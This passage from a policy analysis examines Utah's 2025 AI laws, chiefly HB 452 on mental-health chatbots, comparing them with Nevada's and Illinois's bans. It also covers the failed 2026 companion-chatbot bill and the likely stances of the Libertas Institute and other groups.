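The fourth condition gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company that promises weekly reviews by a psychiatrist and misses one may lose the defense. *Governing AI for Mental Health*, a 2026 comparison of state laws, notes that the statute doesn't define meaningful clinical involvement, so a developer could satisfy that part with little input from clinicians.

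Filing is fairly simple. Under the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Mental Health Chatbot Policy Filing Form* (2026), a supplier submits the policy, a $400 fee and a certification that the policy meets the statute. The supplier must keep the technical documents but need not file them. According to the form, a defective policy might not qualify for the defense, so a filing number does not guarantee protection. The form also requires suppliers to submit revisions promptly, although the statute uses only the word "may". Its checklist cites the wrong section for the policy requirements, which are in section 58-60-118 of the code.

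The "safe harbor" defense applies only in administrative and civil cases about the two kinds of licensing misconduct. It doesn't cover criminal prosecutions or breaches of HB 452's own data, advertising and disclosure rules. If a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm and the family sues for negligence, the supplier can't rely on the defense, though its testing records might help it show that it took reasonable care.

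### How the drafts changed

The enacted section of HB 452 provides only an affirmative defense for suppliers who comply. The official summary at the top of the enrolled bill wrongly states that the bill "creates rebuttable presumptions" for them, a phrase left over from the first draft.

The difference matters because a presumption would have shifted the burden of proof. The Utah Legislature's original bill, printed on February 7, 2025, had two presumptions. A supplier that took reasonable care to follow its policy would have been presumed innocent of licensing misconduct. A supplier that adopted the policy and kept the required documents would also have been presumed not negligent in developing, deploying or monitoring the chatbot. Overcoming either presumption would have taken "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, so an injured user would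 have faced a much harder lawsuit.

Moss's first substitute, dated February 18, replaced both presumptions with the affirmative defense. Suppliers now had to prove that they had fully complied with their policy, whereas reasonable care would have been enough before. The substitute also added the filing requirement and dropped the office's October proposal for protection against negligence claims.

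The same substitute deleted an exception that would have let suppliers share health information with genuine researchers. Under the enacted law, a Utah user can't opt into such sharing, because consent counts only when a health-care provider requests the information. This hampers research in a field with little evidence on long-term effects. The statute still defines "scientific research development", but the definition no longer has any effect.

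The second substitute would have let a supplier share personal data with an "associated third party" in the ordinary course of business, provided it followed federal privacy and security rules. On February 25, a House amendment, also by Moss, replaced that with the narrower exception for contractors that keep the chatbot working. The amendment also narrowed the definition of generative AI to match the one in SB 226. The enrolled bill contains both changes.

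### Nevada and Illinois

Nevada and Illinois also passed laws in 2025, and theirs restrict AI therapy itself. Nevada's AB 406 forbids AI systems to provide mental or behavioral health care or to claim that they can, according to a summary by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board. Human providers there may use AI only for administrative work and must independently review its output. Illinois bars companies from offering therapy through AI alone and limits how licensed clinicians may use it. Fines run up to $15,000 in Nevada and $10,000 in Illinois, compared with $2,500 per violation in Utah.

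An app that advertises AI treatment for depression would break the law in Nevada and Illinois. In Utah it may operate under HB 452, but the statute doesn't license it or declare its service legal. The state can still bring a case for unlicensed practice, and the company then has to prove its defense. Boyd defended Utah's approach in Pluribus News' *Legislators move to rein in AI therapy*, arguing that "the benefits go to those who enable responsible experiments".

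A ban is easier to apply to a product that openly calls itself a therapist, and it doesn't depend on companies adopting safeguards voluntarily. Utah's approach could produce better evidence and safer specialized tools, but only if suppliers find the defense worth the trouble. It is not clear how many have filed a policy. The state treats the filings as public records, so anyone can request them.

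### Enforcement and the 2026 companion-chatbot bill

No fine or lawsuit under HB 452 has come to light, though the division may have resolved complaints without publicity.

The law also leaves a gap around companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. It covers them only if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that they can provide therapy or help with a mental-health condition. By contrast, some states have regulated companion apps but not mental-health care, according to The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025).

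Fiefia tried to fill the gap in 2026 with HB 438, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act. According to Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, the version that left the House would have required chatbots to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a human. It would also have banned content promoting suicide, self-harm or sexual behavior in chats with minors, and required chatbots to offer crisis resources to users who expressed suicidal thoughts. HB 452 doesn't require even a therapy chatbot to offer those resources unless its supplier wants the defense.

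The House passed HB 438 by 68 votes to 1 on February 20. The bill needed 15 votes in the Senate but failed there on March 5, with 12 senators in favor, 15 against and 2 absent, according to the Better Utah Institute's tracker.

The White House called HB 286, Fiefia's separate bill on frontier AI, "unfixable", not HB 438. Broadband Breakfast reports that HB 286 was defeated in the Senate, but PBS Utah's *What's Next for Bills That Didn't Pass the Legislature* (2026) reports that it never left the House, which fits Cabrera's account that it stalled on the House floor. Cox told PBS Utah that the companion-chatbot bill's failure was frustrating and that lawmakers could pass a version in the next session, which begins in January 2027.

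## Where did the Libertas Institute and others stand on each bill?

The Libertas Institute has no known position on SB 226, SB 332 or HB 452. It takes positions on dozens of bills each session, so it may well have taken one on some of these, but calling it a supporter or an opponent of the three would be a guess. The closest evidence is a list of its positions on 2024 bills and testimony that one of its officials gave in another state while Utah's legislature was considering the AI bills. This evidence suggests that Libertas probably liked SB 226 and SB 332, but its principles conflict on HB 452.

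The bills' sponsors have publicly explained their views, as have the Department of Commerce and the Abundance Institute, another Utah think tank. Organized opposition to the three bills is hard to find, though groups may have objected in committee or in private without news coverage.

### What Libertas had published

The Libertas Institute's *Legislation Tracker* for 2024 has no date, and Utah reuses bill numbers every year, so it is easy to mistake for a 2025 list. For example, the tracker shows Libertas backing HB 491, which was a privacy bill in 2024 but a behavioral health bill in 2025. The institute's *Old Tracker* gives the same list as a table, with sponsors and vote counts. Seven entries relate to the AI bills.

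| 2024 bill | Proposal | Libertas | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 91 | Simplify applications to the all-industry sandbox and make agencies suggest reforms | Support | More companies would take part, and the sandbox would find more red tape to cut |
| HB 282 | Have the sandbox office review laws and recommend changes | Support | The program would do more than grant waivers |
| SB 26 | Loosen licensing for mental-health professionals | Support | Utah has a "glaring need" for them |
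| SB 266 | Let two hospital systems run pilot programs with certain controlled substances | Support | New treatments could help with the state's mental-health crisis |
| HB 491 | Tighten privacy rules for government bodies | Support | The state should get the guardrails right early |
| HB 464 | Let people sue social-media companies that have teenage users | Oppose | Companies would have to verify ages, which likely violates the First Amendment |
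| SB 194 | Make social-media companies liable if they don't verify new users' ages | Oppose | Age checks restrict speech and raise privacy concerns |

Rees Empey promoted sandboxes to a Kansas House committee on February 10, 2025, four days before a Utah Senate committee took up SB 226, and repeated most of his testimony to a Kansas Senate committee on March 10. He did not mention Utah's AI bills either time, which means little because he was addressing Kansas lawmakers. His only reference to AI was to a proposal in Congress for a sandbox covering AI in banking.

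Empey said that the results of a sandbox trial can justify "creating smart regulations" as well as repealing old ones, so Libertas does not treat every new rule as a defeat. Empey also said that businesses like having a sandbox as a go-between with regulators, "especially when the sandbox is housed outside of any regulatory agency".

### SB 226 and the customer who doesn't ask

Cullimore wanted to ease the rules for small businesses such as salons but keep notice at the start for financial, legal, medical and mental-health services. According to Utah News Dispatch's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025), he said during the session that in those cases "the consumer should know up front that they are dealing with AI".

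The House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee recommended the bill 7 to 0 on March 4, 2025, with three members absent, according to its report to the Speaker. Both chambers passed it unanimously.

A duty to answer when asked does not help a customer who never suspects that the other party is a machine, and the people least likely to ask are probably also the easiest to mislead. By Cullimore's reasoning, it hardly matters whether a person or a machine books a haircut, and the law still requires notice where the stakes are high. That is persuasive for the salon but much less so for the unlicensed budgeting app, whose users get no notice unless they ask. The safe harbor gives the app's maker a reason to label it anyway, but a business that is confident its bot will answer honestly gains little from that protection.

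The requirement that a question be "clear and unambiguous" is open to a similar objection, since people often hint at their doubts instead of stating them. The reply is that a business shouldn't face a fine because its software misread a vague remark. Both replies depend on ordinary consumer law to catch the worst deception, with or without a label.

No consumer or privacy group appears to have raised these objections publicly while the legislature was considering the bill. The ACLU of Utah's *Legislative Session Report 2025* (2025) lists six priority areas, including the First Amendment and disability rights, but not AI. Groups that would otherwise have examined a disclosure rule may have focused instead on the session's bills on immigration, voting and transgender people.

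Business was not lobbying hard either. The Salt Lake Chamber's *2025 Legislative Watchlist* (2025) marks SB 226, SB 332 and HB 452 as "Monitor". Its *2024 Legislative Watchlist* (2024) uses that label for bills that interest members but on which the Chamber has no specific position. The Chamber had supported the original 2024 act in committee but stayed neutral on the changes. It had little reason to lobby on bills that were passing easily.

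Libertas probably favored SB 226, and this inference is fairly strong. The bill freed licensed trades such as barbering and cosmetology from an automatic disclosure duty in routine exchanges, and Libertas regularly campaigns against burdens on those trades. Libertas also accepts partial relief. In 2024 it supported a separate, shorter license for eyelash technicians while saying that the trade shouldn't need a license at all. SB 226 similarly cut back a mandate without abolishing it. Libertas could have objected to what remained, particularly the new link between disclosure failures and the state's general ban on deceptive practices, but that would have been a reason to want a bolder bill rather than to keep the 2024 rules.

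### SB 332 and the survival of the AI office

Nobody appears to have argued publicly for letting the Office of AI Policy lapse. The Senate had passed SB 332 by March 3, according to its message to the House. No vote count for the bill has turned up, but every legislator who voted for SB 226 also voted for the same extension.

Cox was the program's most enthusiastic advocate. Sollitt reported that the governor said at an AI summit in December 2024 that "it's revolutionizing the regulatory sphere in our country". Margaret Busse, who headed the Department of Commerce, joined Cox in defending the program in June 2025. Neither is on record about SB 332 in particular. ALEC's praise for the mitigation agreements concerned the 2024 act, so it doesn't endorse any 2025 bill, but it is most relevant to SB 332, which preserved those agreements.

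Libertas is more likely to have supported this bill than the other two. Its backing for HB 91 and HB 282 shows that it wanted Utah's existing sandbox to attract more companies and lessons from it to lead to proposals for the legislature. The AI office's program has much the same aims.

There are reasons for doubt, though. The office sits inside the department that licenses many of Utah's occupations, and Empey told Kansas lawmakers that businesses prefer a sandbox outside any regulatory agency. Libertas had also spent years promoting a single sandbox for every industry, so it might ask why AI needs its own. And the AI office's research had just led to a bill that put new duties on companies, which a free-market group may not want from a regulatory relief program. None of these is a reason to close the office, since an extension leaves time to redesign it.

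The institute's record on expiry dates doesn't indicate its position on this bill. In 2024 it opposed a bill to remove the expiry date from a film tax credit, but it did so because it objected to subsidizing film studios.

Critics usually object that sandboxes expose customers to products that haven't met the normal rules. Empey responds that programs reject applications that would obviously cause harm, and that companies can be expelled or sued. This answer is reasonable for drone insurance but weaker for medicine or therapy, where the harm may not be obvious in advance or easy to repair with a lawsuit. In such cases, Utah's AI office can write stricter safeguards into an agreement, as it did with Legion Health.

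### HB 452 and the argument over AI therapy

Moss presented HB 452, which passed unanimously, as a response to mental-health chatbots. Utah is short of mental-health professionals, and he was excited by the idea of a "therapist in your pocket". But he was also concerned about sensitive data, advertising and deceptive practices, Utah News Dispatch reported. He aimed the bill at chatbots that people use on their own, not at software that helps clinicians summarize sessions, draft treatment plans and update records.

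The Department of Commerce supported the bill from the start, since its AI office had proposed much of it. Nina de Lacy, the psychiatrist who wrote about the review with the office's director, also supported it. According to the SCI Institute, she said the question was no longer whether to regulate these chatbots but whether the state could do it intelligently. She made the comment after the law passed, about a process she had helped document, so it does not show how therapists in general saw the bill.

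The clearest outside endorsement came from Taylor Barkley, the Abundance Institute's director of public policy. Barkley called the "no greater risk" standard for testing chatbots a favorite part of the law, according to MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI*. In an op-ed, Barkley urged other states to copy Utah's labeling and targeted rules instead of banning AI therapy tools. Barkley had used such a tool when no human counselor was available, and writes that it was probably not perfect but that human therapists aren't either.

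The op-ed compares a chatbot with having no counselor, not with a licensed therapist, so it is a better argument against a ban than for the standard that Barkley praised. Both endorsements came after the bill became law, so they don't show that the Abundance Institute worked to pass it.

No therapists' association, patient group or AI company appears to have campaigned against HB 452. This may be partly because the state's review had given many of them a chance to be heard before anyone drafted the bill. Critics concerned about safety could still object that the mandatory rules don't address the quality of a chatbot's advice, though supporters can answer that the bill's legal defense rewards companies for clinical review and testing. Developers could object to the paperwork the defense requires, which MultiState calls "pretty extensive", but a company can skip it if it is willing to do without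 the defense.

The bill's legal defense fits well with the mental health policies Libertas supported in 2024. The institute backed looser licensing so that more people could offer care, as well as pilot programs for unconventional treatments. The defense makes licensing less of a barrier to new services, and Libertas might have seen it as a way around an occupational monopoly.

The rest of the bill is harder to reconcile with the institute's views, because its rules on disclosure, advertising and data bind private companies. Libertas cares about privacy, and it praised the 2024 privacy bill, which Moss also sponsored, for setting guardrails early. But that bill bound government bodies, as did most of the privacy measures on the institute's list. Its opposition to the social-media bills is also a poor guide, because it objected to age checks and lawsuits, while HB 452 requires no age check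 and gives enforcement to the Division of Consumer Protection. Any guess about its position would be weak. If Libertas had supported the bill, it would most likely have done so for the defense while complaining about the duties.

Libertas's 2024 arguments apply more directly to HB 438, the companion-chatbot bill that failed in 2026. According to a Better Utah Institute summary, operators could have avoided liability for violating the bill's rules on minors by using state-approved age-verification methods. Companies would have had a strong incentive to check everyone's age, which is what Libertas had objected to in HB 464. The Senate rejected HB 438 even though Cullimore sponsored it there, so the agreement behind HB 452 evidently didn't extend to every rule for chatbots.

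### The federal moratorium and HB 286

The 2025 alignments held only in part once the dispute shifted to AI developers and federal policy. In July 2025 the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but a later executive order from President Trump threatened lawsuits over such laws. Deseret News (2026) reported that, according to Utah's Senate leaders, the White House had "backed away" from suing over the state's approach. Cullimore warned that HB 286, Fiefia's bill on frontier AI, could conflict with the order's intent, and he wanted changes so that it would not dictate how companies develop their models. Busse agreed that Utah should regulate how businesses deploy AI and leave its development alone, but she also told Deseret News that the state regards AI algorithms as product features to regulate, not as protected speech. The Abundance Institute, which had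 praised HB 452, was much warier of Fiefia's bills. Its senior fellow Kevin Frazier said they blamed AI for deeper mental-health problems and could raise First Amendment concerns, and its chief executive, Chris Koopman, thought it a mistake to focus so heavily on AI just because it is disruptive. The Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group, supported HB 286, which would have protected employees of large developers who reported safety concerns. No Libertas position on the moratorium or HB 286 has turned up, and its earlier stances conflict here too. Its free-speech objections to the social-media bills resemble Frazier's, but in 2024 it also backed SB 57, a bill asserting Utah's sovereignty against federal directives. That position would be hard to reconcile with support for a federal ban on state AI laws.
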